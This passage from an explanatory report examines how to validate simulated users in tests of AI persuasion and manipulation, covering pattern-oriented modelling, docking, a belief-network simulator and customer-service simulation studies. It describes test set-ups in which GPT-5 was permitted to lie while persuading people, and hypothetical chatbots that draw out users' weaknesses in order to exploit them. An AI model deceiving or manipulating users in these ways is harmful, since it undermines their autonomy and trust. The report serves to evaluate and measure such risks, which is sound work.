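Statistical correction can therefore support a claim about the size of an effect, but only for a system that real people have already used, in a setting like the one they used it in. Each new model needs new participants. If a developer recruits 100 people per model and belief change has a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change extends about 2.9 points either way. Adding 10,000 simulated people whose answers have a correlation of 0.3 with those of real people reduces that margin to 2.8 points.

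## Pattern-oriented validation: matching several features of human belief change at once

Statistical correction requires new participants for each new system because it doesn't explain why people changed their minds. If simulated users changed their minds for the same reasons as people, the simulator could be trusted more widely, even with a chatbot that no participant had used. But many different reasons could produce the same average belief change of 8 points, a problem called equifinality. Ecologists who simulate animals face the same problem and address it by requiring one model to reproduce several observed patterns at once.

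This approach is called pattern-oriented modelling. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues presented it in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (*Science*, 2005) as a general strategy for building and testing agent-based models. A pattern is any observable regularity in the real system. Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, give the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. Several mechanisms could produce these cycles, but knowing how the cycles vary with the weather, latitude and type of predator narrows the choice.

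The modeller first lists patterns at different levels, such as what individuals do, how the population is made up and how it changes over time. The modeller then sets a success criterion for each pattern, which can be as simple as whether a trend goes in the right direction. Next, the modeller builds competing versions of one mechanism into the same model, runs each one, and rejects any that fail to reproduce all the patterns. If several versions survive, testing them against more patterns may separate them. The modeller can reject combinations of numerical settings in the same way, much as in approximate Bayesian computation.

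Topping and colleagues applied this to a model of field voles. Among other things, the model had to reproduce, to within 2 per cent, a density of 75 females per hectare in the breeding season and a sex ratio that went from even in spring to nearly two females per male by July. They left out the number of males because it follows from these two patterns. They let the fitted settings, such as the size of a vole's territory, take any value, then compared the resulting values with field studies. An implausible value would have suggested that the model fitted for the wrong reasons.

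### Six patterns in the behaviour of trout

In *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, Railsback and Harvey (2002) used patterns to find out how trout choose where to feed. Faster water carries more food, up to a point, but swimming in it takes energy. Shallow water protects small fish from larger fish that would eat them, but it exposes big fish to birds and other land predators.

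Their model divided 184 metres of a Californian creek into cells, each with its own depth and speed of water. Every simulated day, each fish moved to the best cell within its reach, and larger fish ate first. The researchers tried three definitions of "best". Under the growth rule, a fish chose the cell where it would gain the most weight that day. Under the survival rule, it chose the cell where it was least likely to die that day from anything except starvation. The third rule maximised what they call expected maturity:

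P(surviving other dangers for 90 days) × P(not starving for 90 days) × (share of adult size reached by then)

They tuned the full model only to make growth and survival rates reasonable for that creek. They then tested each rule against six patterns from published studies of real fish, having decided beforehand what would count as success.

| Pattern in real trout | Growth rule | Survival rule | Expected maturity |
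|---|---|---|---|
| The biggest fish holds the best feeding place, and the next biggest takes over when it is gone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the edge of the stream in a flood and return afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young fish use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young fish use shallower water when predatory fish are present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adults feed in faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
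| Fish accept more danger when food is scarce | No | No | Yes |

To test the last pattern, the researchers cut the food supply by two thirds. Fish following the growth rule stayed where they were, because their cell still had the most food. Fish following the survival rule ignored food. Under the expected maturity rule, starving within 90 days became a real possibility, and the four largest of the five fish immediately moved to a cell with more food and twice the daily risk of death. Because this behaviour emerged from the rule without anyone programming hungry fish to take risks, it counts as evidence for the rule.

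All three rules passed the flood pattern, so it did not help distinguish them. Passing expected maturity on the predator pattern was somewhat lenient. Field studies had found that young fish moved to water that was both shallower and faster. With expected maturity, the average depth fell from 35 to 27 centimetres, but the speed hardly changed (from 20.5 to 21 centimetres per second). Railsback and Harvey explain that their creek had shallow water at many speeds, whereas the shallow parts of an experimental channel used in an earlier study were mostly fast. That is reasonable, but a stricter judge might give the rule five out of six, which is still well above the growth rule's three.

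### Why several rough patterns can beat one exact fit

None of these tests is precise, and many wrong models would put fish in faster water in summer. The tests are stronger in combination. If a wrong simulator has an even chance of passing each of six rough tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all six is (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 1 in 64.

An exact match to one number can be much weaker evidence than a match to several features, because the simulator may have a setting that controls that number. If simulated users have a "persuadability" setting, a tester can adjust it until the average belief change is exactly 8.0 points, even if the mechanism is wrong. But if the users always move by equal steps in the chatbot's direction, no value of the setting will make them move early and then drift back, which shows that the mechanism is wrong.

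The 1 in 64 chance assumes that the six tests are independent. If they measured closely related things, such as the average belief change, the average final rating and the share of people who changed their minds, a simulator that passed one would usually pass the rest. Its chance of passing all six might be closer to 1 in 2. This is why ecologists look for patterns at different levels.

The tester must also choose the patterns before seeing the output. Suppose there are 20 candidate patterns, and a wrong simulator has an even chance of matching each. It then has a 98 per cent chance of matching at least six, and a tester who reports only six matches can show a perfect record. This can happen without dishonesty, since people looking at a simulation naturally notice what looks familiar.

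*Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* (2020) observes that experts often disagree about which features of a system are important and tend to focus on the ones they know. It recommends that modellers state which patterns they used and why, and show that wrong assumptions reproduce the important patterns badly, as the growth and survival rules did for trout.

Topping and colleagues also warn against fitting a model too closely to a pattern when the published data leave out what caused it. They often had to recreate the conditions of the original field study in detail before their model matched it. In a persuasion trial, such conditions might include a limit on the length of the chatbot's messages. If the simulation left out that limit, tuning it to match the trial would fit it to people's reactions to a different conversation.

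### Why believable transcripts are weak evidence

Simulations with language-model agents rarely meet this standard. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers that used such agents to simulate people interacting. Subjective validation was the only main validation method in 22 of the papers, and 15 used no other kind.

| Method of validation | Papers using it as a main method | Papers using it as support |
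|---|---|---|
| Judgement by experts, crowd workers or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 | 4 |

Some papers used more than one method. Most relied on a single run of the simulation, although a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. None included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, which would show how far the results depend on the settings.

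The most common method is similar to pattern-oriented validation but usually lacks a criterion for failure, without which it can't reject any simulator. Researchers often ran the simulation, noticed something that resembled human society, and argued for the resemblance in words. In one simulated epidemic, for example, they pointed out that agents stayed at home and quarantined, as people did during COVID-19.

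Asking judges whether the agents are believable has other problems. People without training are poor at recognising AI-generated text, and some test designs make it easier for the agents to pass. For example, a judge asked whether a person wrote a single message may miss differences that would be obvious with a real message beside it. In numerical comparisons, language models' messages tend to be longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. Some papers also used a language model to judge whether the language-model agents were believable.

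Believability might not matter, even if it can be judged reliably. Larooij and Törnberg note that researchers who simulate a social media platform usually want to know how an algorithm affects its users, but often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. The algorithm's effect depends much more on when and how users react to each other. Similarly, a simulated customer in a manipulation test can complain in natural language and still buy when a real customer would have left. Chen's simulated customers resisted too little, which is much the same fault.

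Matching the direction of a pattern may not be enough either. One simulation in the review reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike leads others to follow, but more strongly than in people. It would pass a check of direction alone, but a tester who relied on it would overestimate the effect of social pressure.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate how AI companies, regulators and funders react to benchmark scores. They describe validation as still an open problem for simulations of this kind, and they treat their results as hypotheses to investigate rather than predictions.

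### Following belief through a conversation

For persuasion, the fullest attempt to check a simulator against several features of human behaviour is PersuasionTrace, the framework that Moore and colleagues built around their belief-network simulator. It has the main elements of pattern-oriented validation (competing mechanisms, several tests and detailed human data), although they do not use that term.

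The data come from 255 conversations, each with a different person in the United States. GPT-5 argued for a statement if the person's initial agreement was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. Its instructions allowed it to lie and limited its messages to 300 characters. Participants rated their agreement before the conversation, after every message from GPT-5, and at the end. Most conversations had four turns. In one condition, 106 people discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, for between two and ten turns. Another 24 people talked to the model by voice. People's ratings changed significantly more in these two conditions and in the standard text condition than in a control group of only nine people who discussed something unrelated.

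The most useful patterns come from 84 people who all discussed the statement "Social media are making people stupid". The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group these people by how their ratings changed over time. The 44 people in one group ended only about 4 points further in GPT-5's direction than they started. The other 40 ended about 44 points further. They moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back and settled.

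The average over both groups is about 23 points, which describes neither group. A simulator in which every user moved 23 points would match the average but greatly exaggerate the effect on half the users and underestimate it on the rest. Measuring belief only before and after would also miss the drift back.

The data show that many people barely moved while others moved a lot, but they don't show that there are two kinds of people. An algorithm set to find two groups will find two even if people's reactions vary smoothly from small to large, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that total movement accounts for most of the difference between the groups. People who agreed more strongly at the start were also more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because they had more room to lower their agreement when GPT-5 argued against them. The evidence for the drift back comes from 40 people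 and one statement, and answering the same question after each message may itself have steadied their answers.

The evidence on emotional appeals is too unsettled to use as a test. Among the 84 people, those whose conversations were one standard deviation more emotional than average had about twice the odds of being in the group that moved. But in 32 conversations about a range of statements, emotion had no detectable relationship with belief change. In those conversations, people moved less when GPT-5 emphasised its own credibility, as they also did in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. Like the findings from the DeepMind trials, these are only correlations.

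### A simulator with explicit beliefs

To build a belief network for a statement, one language model proposes four beliefs that bear on it and the connections between them. Another model estimates how likely each combination of true and false beliefs is, and the researchers calculate from these estimates how strongly each belief depends on the others. They built 27 networks this way and removed beliefs that had no path to the main statement, which left an average of 3.45 related beliefs per network. The networks represent language models' estimates of how beliefs fit together, because the researchers did not use people's answers to build them.

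A language model splits the chatbot's message into claims and estimates how much each claim supports the chatbot's side (p, from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to each belief (r, from 0 to 1), and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A fixed rule uses these estimates to update the beliefs before a language model writes the reply.

The rule starts by calculating the force of the claim and its direction:

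f = φr/3 and u = 2(p − 0.5)

Here φ is the strength of the claim's rhetoric for this user. Some simulated users respond only to logic, some only to emotion, and some only to authority. The rule multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + fu if u is positive and divides them by 1 + f|u| if u is negative.

Suppose a chatbot arguing that social media make people stupid mentions a study of attention spans. The simulated user thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that short videos reduce attention span. If φ is 1.5, r is 0.8 and p is 0.9, then f is 0.4, u is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.32. The odds rise from 0.667 to 0.88, which makes the probability 46.8 per cent. Suppose also that the user would give the main statement 80 per cent if short videos do reduce attention span and 30 per cent if they don't. Agreement with the main statement then rises from 50 to 53.4 per cent. A message with several good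 claims would raise agreement further.

### How the simulators compared

Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two prompted language models. One played a person with a given starting belief. The other also had a description of the belief network in its prompt, but no rule for updating it. The table shows the results, converted to points on the 100-point scale where that applies.

| Test | People | Belief network | Plain prompt | Prompt describing the network |
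|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score, out of 100 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Replay error | 15.07 | 14.29 | 14.54 | 14.50 |
| Difference between arguing for and against | Not measured | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | Not measured | −6.9 | +7.6 | +9.8 |
| Rank of the repeating persuader among six | Not measured | 6th | 2nd | 1st |

For the human-likeness score, GPT-5.4 read a conversation together with the belief ratings and scored how human the person seemed. Larooij and Törnberg criticise using language models to judge believability, although this judge also had access to how the ratings changed. GPT-5.4's scores evidently distinguished both prompted simulators from people, but not the belief network. That may be a limit of the judge, which comes from the same family as the model that writes the belief network's replies. The sample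 was also small. Moore and colleagues report scoring 50 conversations of each kind, though their standard human condition had only 32.

Replay error compares simulators with people more directly. The 84 people who discussed social media with GPT-5 also rated the related beliefs before and after the conversation. For each person, the researchers started each simulator from similar beliefs, ran the conversation three times, and measured how far the simulator's final beliefs and belief changes were from the person's. They also compared people with others who had started from similar beliefs, which was possible for 76 of the 84. The best and worst simulators differed by only a quarter of a point, and Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

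All three simulators had a lower error than the human comparison, but this kind of average error favors typical answers, so the result doesn't mean that they reproduced human behavior better than real people would. Suppose final ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. Always predicting the average would be off by about 12 points on average, while using one random person's rating to predict another's would be off by about 17. A simulator whose users all behaved alike could therefore have a low replay error while failing to reproduce the differences that make some people vulnerable.

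The next test measured whether a simulator was easier to persuade in one direction than the other. In one pair of conversations, GPT-5 moved the model whose prompt described the network 92 points in favour of letting felons regain the right to vote when it started almost certain that they should not, but could not move it at all when it started almost certain that they should. The belief network had the smallest average difference over 54 matched pairs, but there is no human figure for comparison. The ideal difference may not be zero, because some statements have better arguments on one side and real people might show a difference too.

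The repetition test used a persuader that gave no reasons. When arguing for a statement, it wrote only "This proposition is true", followed by the statement, at every turn. The table shows how much further this persuader moved each simulator than GPT-5 did. Repetition moved both prompted simulators further than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plainly prompted simulator started at 2.7 and ended at 3.0 with GPT-5 and at 92 with the repeated sentence.

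The choice of simulator changed how the persuaders ranked. Moore and colleagues tested the repeating persuader alongside GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 405 conversations for each persuader and simulator. With the plain prompt, only one of the five language models was more persuasive than the repeating persuader, and none was when the prompt described the network. With the belief network, all five were. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also substantially less persuasive with the belief network than with either prompted simulator.

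This is a good reason to reject the two prompted simulators for ranking persuaders. The study did not test the repeating persuader on people, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models that supplied the most information persuaded people most. A developer who relied on either prompted simulator could conclude that a skilled persuader is less risky than a program that repeats one sentence. Both simulators ran without step-by-step reasoning, so a different set-up might do better, but a tester would have to show that.

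The results are weaker evidence for the belief network, because its design largely guarantees two of its successes. A bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority, so φ should be close to zero and the belief should hardly change. The rule also multiplies the odds for a supporting claim and divides them by the same amount for an equally strong opposing one, which favours a small difference between arguing for and against. The behaviour of Railsback and Harvey's hungry trout was more convincing because nobody had written it into the model's rule.

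Moore and colleagues also did not test whether the belief network reproduces the patterns they found in people, in which one group barely moves and another moves early and then drifts back. The drift would be a demanding test because, if all of a chatbot's claims favour its own side, the rule can only push the user further in that direction. Drifting back would require some other process, such as forgetting an argument or having second thoughts about it. If larger human samples confirm the drift, the rule will probably have to change.

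The belief network also leaves out much of what a manipulator might exploit. Moore and colleagues note that it does not represent influences such as trust built up in a relationship or threats to a person's identity. Building a network for every subject may also be impractical, since people differ in which beliefs they consider relevant.

### Patterns for a manipulation simulator

If a simulator passed a broad set of tests, a tester would have some reason to trust its ranking of new systems, as long as the patterns tested covered the kinds of influence those systems use. Measuring the size of an effect would still require statistical correction. Failures are easier to interpret. For example, a simulator that is persuaded by repetition alone should not be used to compare persuaders, even if it closely matches the human average.

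The table lists patterns a tester could choose from, drawn from human results in this and earlier trials. The choice should depend on the claim. An estimate of lasting harm requires a simulator that reproduces forgetting over months, but a comparison of two chatbots over a single conversation does not. The tester should set a criterion for each pattern before running the simulator, and question simulated users at the same points in the conversation as the real participants.

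| Pattern to match | Human data | Main weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|
| The average belief change straight after a conversation | Yes: Hackenburg and colleagues | Paid participants and mostly political subjects |
| Many people barely move while others move a lot | Some: Moore and colleagues, 84 people | One statement |
| Belief moves early, then drifts partly back | Some: Moore and colleagues, 40 people | One statement, and repeated questions may affect the answers |
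| Most of the effect fades within months | Yes: Hackenburg and colleagues | Covers only people who answered the follow-up |
| Bare repetition persuades less than argument | Indirect: Hackenburg and colleagues on information | No direct test in PersuasionTrace |
| The difference between arguing for and against a statement | No matched human conversations in PersuasionTrace | The right value is unknown |
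| More manipulative tactics do not reliably increase the effect | Yes: Akbulut and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues | Few tested systems and low stakes |
| The response to emotional appeals | Conflicting: Moore and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues | Correlations only |
| Users object to disagreement more than to error | Yes: Huang | Language models labelled the messages |
| Actions change less than beliefs | Yes: Akbulut and colleagues, Costello and colleagues | Small sums and mock posts |
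| Attachment grows over weeks while enjoyment falls | Yes: Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks at most |
| The response of especially vulnerable people | Very little | Trials such as Sabour and colleagues' exclude many of them |

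## Docking: whether different simulators give the same answer

In docking, a tester puts the same question to two independently built simulators and checks whether their answers are equivalent. This requires no human data, unlike pattern-oriented validation, which requires detailed data. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues introduced the method in *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996) and named it after the joining of two dissimilar spacecraft in orbit.

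### Rebuilding one model inside another

Robert Axelrod built a simple model of how culture spreads. Villages sit on a square grid, and each has five cultural attributes, such as dress or language, each with 15 possible values. At each step, the program randomly picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the two villages match on that attribute, the first village copies the neighbour on another attribute where they differ. A village that shares two of the five attributes with the chosen neighbour therefore copies it two times in five, and one that shares none never does. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. On a 10 by 10 grid, about 20 cultural regions survived. Surprisingly, fewer survived on a 20 by 20 grid.

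Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, is a much bigger model than Axelrod's. Its inhabitants search for sugar, trade, fight, reproduce and fall ill. To dock the two models, Epstein and Axtell stopped the inhabitants from moving, put one on every cell and let each see only its four neighbours. They also replaced Sugarscape's rule for cultural change with Axelrod's.

One difference between Axelrod's program and Sugarscape remained because it seemed too small to matter. Axelrod's program picks a village at random each time, so one village may act twice before another acts at all, whereas Sugarscape works through a shuffled list, so each village acts once per round.

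The two programs gave statistically indistinguishable results in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the twelfth, on the 20 by 20 grid, Axelrod's program ended with 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape with 9.23. When the researchers made Sugarscape choose inhabitants as Axelrod's program did, its average rose to 14.8, which was statistically indistinguishable from Axelrod's result.

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three grades of agreement:

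- Numerical identity: both models produce exactly the same numbers.
- Distributional equivalence: a statistical test cannot tell their results apart.
- Relational equivalence: both show the same relationships between variables, such as fewer regions on the larger grid.

Before the repair, the 20 by 20 result met only the weakest grade. Sugarscape's average was far too low, but it did drop from the 10 by 10 grid to the 20 by 20 grid, which was the finding Axelrod cared about.

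Once the models matched, the researchers could change one feature at a time. Letting the inhabitants move again cut the number of surviving cultures from about 20 to 1.1, so the diversity in Axelrod's model depended on villages staying in place. The whole exercise took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours.

The agreement showed that Axelrod's results were not an accident of his program. It couldn't show that his rule was right, because Epstein and Axtell had copied the rule. Nor is any of this evidence about real cultures, and the researchers say that docking would not replace a comparison with the outside world.

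### Choices that nobody thought important

A later case shows how many details can go unnoticed in a model that fits on one page. In *Making Models Match*, Wilensky and Rand (2007) describe their attempt to reproduce a model by Axelrod and Ross Hammond. Each agent has one of four colours and a rule for whether to help agents of its own colour and whether to help others. Helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the recipient's by three. In the original, most agents came to help only their own colour, a strategy the modellers call ethnocentric.

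Wilensky wrote the first version while listening to a talk by Axelrod. It looked right, but a graduate student compared the two programs and found clear differences. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent.

| Measure | Original | First version | After correcting the measures | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| Cooperative actions | 74.2 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
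| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 74.7 |

Rand first suspected that the mismatch came from how agents interacted. In Wilensky's program two neighbours acted at the same moment, while in the original they took turns. Rand rewrote that part, but the results did not change. He and Wilensky then proved that the two methods always have the same net effect.

Next, Rand found that the student had misread a variable called "cc-count". It was the number of agents that cooperate with everyone, but she had taken it for the number of cooperative encounters. Correcting the measures made the mismatch slightly worse.

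The important differences were in timing. Wilensky's agents reproduced before they interacted, so newcomers could not benefit from help before reproducing, and the population stayed smaller. His program also went through the agents in the same order every time, which gave some of them a permanent advantage in competing for space. After both were changed, two of the three measures matched. Cooperation was still statistically different, but Wilensky and Rand accepted the result because the original paper's main claim concerned ethnocentrism.

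A manipulation test involves many choices of this kind. For example, the simulated user may or may not see its own earlier belief ratings or be able to end the conversation. One team might count a person as persuaded after any movement towards the chatbot's side, while another might require the person to cross the midpoint of the scale. Published descriptions often omit such details, and a second team that rebuilds the test from the description will find out which ones matter. Wilensky and Rand advise replicators to make a first attempt before looking at the original code, because seeing it early can lead them to copy its choices without noticing.

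### The grade of agreement that a claim needs

Language models choose words partly at random, so two simulators will almost never produce identical numbers. Exact matches are useful mainly for checking that the non-random parts of a simulator, such as the code that calculates belief change, still work after somebody edits them.

To rank two chatbots, a tester needs relational equivalence, meaning that different simulators put the chatbots in the same order. Suppose one simulator gives average belief changes of 12 points for chatbot A and 8 for chatbot B, and another gives 5 and 3. The second simulator's changes are less than half as large, but A produces the larger change in both. Agreement is more convincing with more chatbots, since two unrelated rankings of five would match completely only once in 120 times.

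Stating a belief change in points requires closer agreement between simulators. Their averages have to agree within a margin that the tester can tolerate. The two simulators above don't agree that closely, so they can't support a claim that A moves people by 12 points, or even by more than 10. A claim about the people who are most affected requires the simulators' whole distributions to agree, not only their averages.

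Axtell and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants two models to look distributionally equivalent can run them fewer times, because the usual statistical test is designed to detect a difference, and fewer runs make a difference harder to detect. If belief changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and each simulator plays 50 users, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 3 points. A gap of 5 points would then not be significant, and the tester could report that the simulators are equivalent.

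Axtell and colleagues suggest reversing the burden of proof, so that the modeller has to show the results differ by no more than a stated margin. A common test is whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points either way. With 50 users per simulator, the interval extends 4.9 points either way, so the simulators fail even if their averages are identical. With 1,000 users each, it extends 1.1 points. An observed difference of 0.5 points then gives an interval from −0.6 to 1.6, and the simulators pass.

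Relational agreement is fairly common in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. *HAS-Bench* (2026) measures whether agents do better with help from a person, played by a language model. On a subset of 60 tasks, the help improved results with each of four simulators, but by different amounts. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user and as the judge. By contrast, the ranking of Moore and colleagues' persuaders changed with the simulator.

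Those three comparisons also differ in how much their simulators had in common. Axtell and colleagues use "docking" only for comparing models with distinct mechanisms, and call rewriting the same model a "reimplementation". Swapping one language model for another under the same prompt is closer to a reimplementation. A prompted language model and a belief network are a better pair for docking because they produce changes of mind in different ways.

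### The same customer played by different models

Two studies from 2026 compared simulators with each other and with real people, so they can show whether the level of agreement between simulators indicates how accurate they are. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent has to change an order or a booking for a customer. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and, where the task requires it, the customer has received the right information.

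Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulated customer therefore changed the agent's measured success rate by up to 8.9 percentage points.

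The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. To compare the two kinds of customer, they calculated

Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> |h<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>|

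where h<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub> are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level i, and w<sub>i</sub> is the share of human conversations at that level.

The agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with American participants and an average of 50 per cent of the time with the simulated customer. These overall rates are close because errors at different difficulty levels mostly cancelled out. The average gap at a given level was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent of the Americans.

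Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from the design. If the agent completes a task 30 per cent of the time, it has a 17 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, and the task would then count as impossible. The agent would do better on that task with any new set of customers, human or simulated. This can't explain why the agent did so much worse with people on the moderate tasks.

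The error was also larger for some groups of participants than for others. The table covers the American participants, whom the researchers recruited as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The last column shows the results when the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite.

| Participants | Success rate, per cent | Average gap from simulation, points | Change in the gap with a less polite simulator |
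|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 | +2.4 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 | +5.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 | −4.9 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 | −0.3 |

Simulated customers were the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The difference between the dialects was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 members, so its figures are rough. Outside the United States, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

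Making the simulator less polite improved its match with Indian and Kenyan participants but slightly worsened it for Nigerians. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city narrowed the gap between simulator and participants by 7.9 points for Indians but widened it by 8.6 for Kenyans. No single prompt suited every group, and the researchers could not have known which prompt suited which group without the human participants.

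The conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent of the failures. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5 per cent and the customer in 62.2 per cent, often through a misunderstanding or an incomplete request.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

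The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models simulating users, and its highest success rate was 77.8 per cent.

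The researchers call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to the customers' behaviour. They counted what customers did using word lists and simple patterns, so the figures are approximate. The table shows percentages of the customer's messages.

| The customer's message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Has three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
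| Proposes a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person answered the agent's questions in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the details in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person repeatedly wrote "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

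Simulated customers also varied much less than real ones in tone, patience and level of detail. Google Research built *ConvApparel*, a collection of conversations about buying clothes, to expose similar faults, including unusual patience and an encyclopaedic knowledge of the subject.

More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and customers' ratings of the agent into a score out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, GPT-4o mini scored 72.1 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Asking directly for realism did not help either. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed uncertainty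 twice as often as people did.

Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation erred in the opposite direction, with success rates below the human rate of 63.6 per cent. Zhou and colleagues think these models followed the task instructions poorly. Averaging them with the general-purpose models might have given a result close to the human rate, but only because unrelated errors happened to offset each other.

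### What may carry over to manipulation

Neither study measured beliefs, and in both of them the customer and the agent wanted the same outcome. In a manipulation test their interests conflict, so the studies' figures, including the 14-point excess in the best case, don't show how much a simulator would overstate belief change.

Simulated users' excessive cooperation probably carries over in some form. Chen's simulated customers resisted a sales agent too little, as one would expect if a model stays helpful while playing a customer. But a simulator that cooperates over a refund may still disagree in an argument. The simulated users in Huang's study disputed mistaken replies much more often than real people did. A simulator could easily be both too patient with a pushy chatbot and too quick to correct a false claim.

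Simulated users' cooperation could distort measurements of propensity in either direction. A customer who accepts everything gives the system no reason to apply pressure, while one who volunteers everything gives it more to exploit. Suppose chatbot A asks friendly questions until users reveal a weakness and then exploits it, while chatbot B exploits only what users mention unprompted. Real people volunteer little, so A would manipulate them far more often than B would. But if simulated users describe their debts in the first message, the two chatbots might look equally bad. Testers can control this by deciding in advance what the user reveals and when, as the anchors in ImpactBench partly do.

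The uneven errors between groups are more concerning. If a simulator wrongly predicts how older speakers of a minority dialect return a water bottle, we have little reason to trust its predictions of how they respond to flattery or fear. This inference comes from a different kind of task, but it fits survey results, where simulators also represented some groups much worse than others.

### Why disagreement is more informative than agreement

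Most of the general-purpose simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study made the agent seem better than it was, so a tester who tried several of them would probably have found similar results that were wrong in the same way. Agreement between simulators is useful for showing that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but the researchers say that it "cannot replace a human check" for claims about real users.

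How much agreement is worth depends on whether the simulators make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study two language models that judge the same claims. If the models are wrong with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

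The formula also applies when we use each of two simulators to determine which of two chatbots is more manipulative. Suppose each simulator is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Simulators agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Suppose two simulators each have a 20 per cent chance of producing a wrong ranking. If their errors are independent, a ranking they agree on has only a 6 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors always coincide, they always agree, and the chance stays at 20 per cent. A very high rate of agreement may therefore mean that the second simulator adds no information.

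Different simulators' errors are probably correlated, since language models learn from overlapping text and share many of their errors. Choosing models from different companies helps only somewhat. Among the 15 openly available models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar for the two kinds of pair. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, it was 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs and 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With another, it was 8.9 and 8.4 per cent. The models were judging facts rather than playing people, so the exact figures may not apply to simulators.

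Adding more simulators soon stops helping too. If n simulators have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

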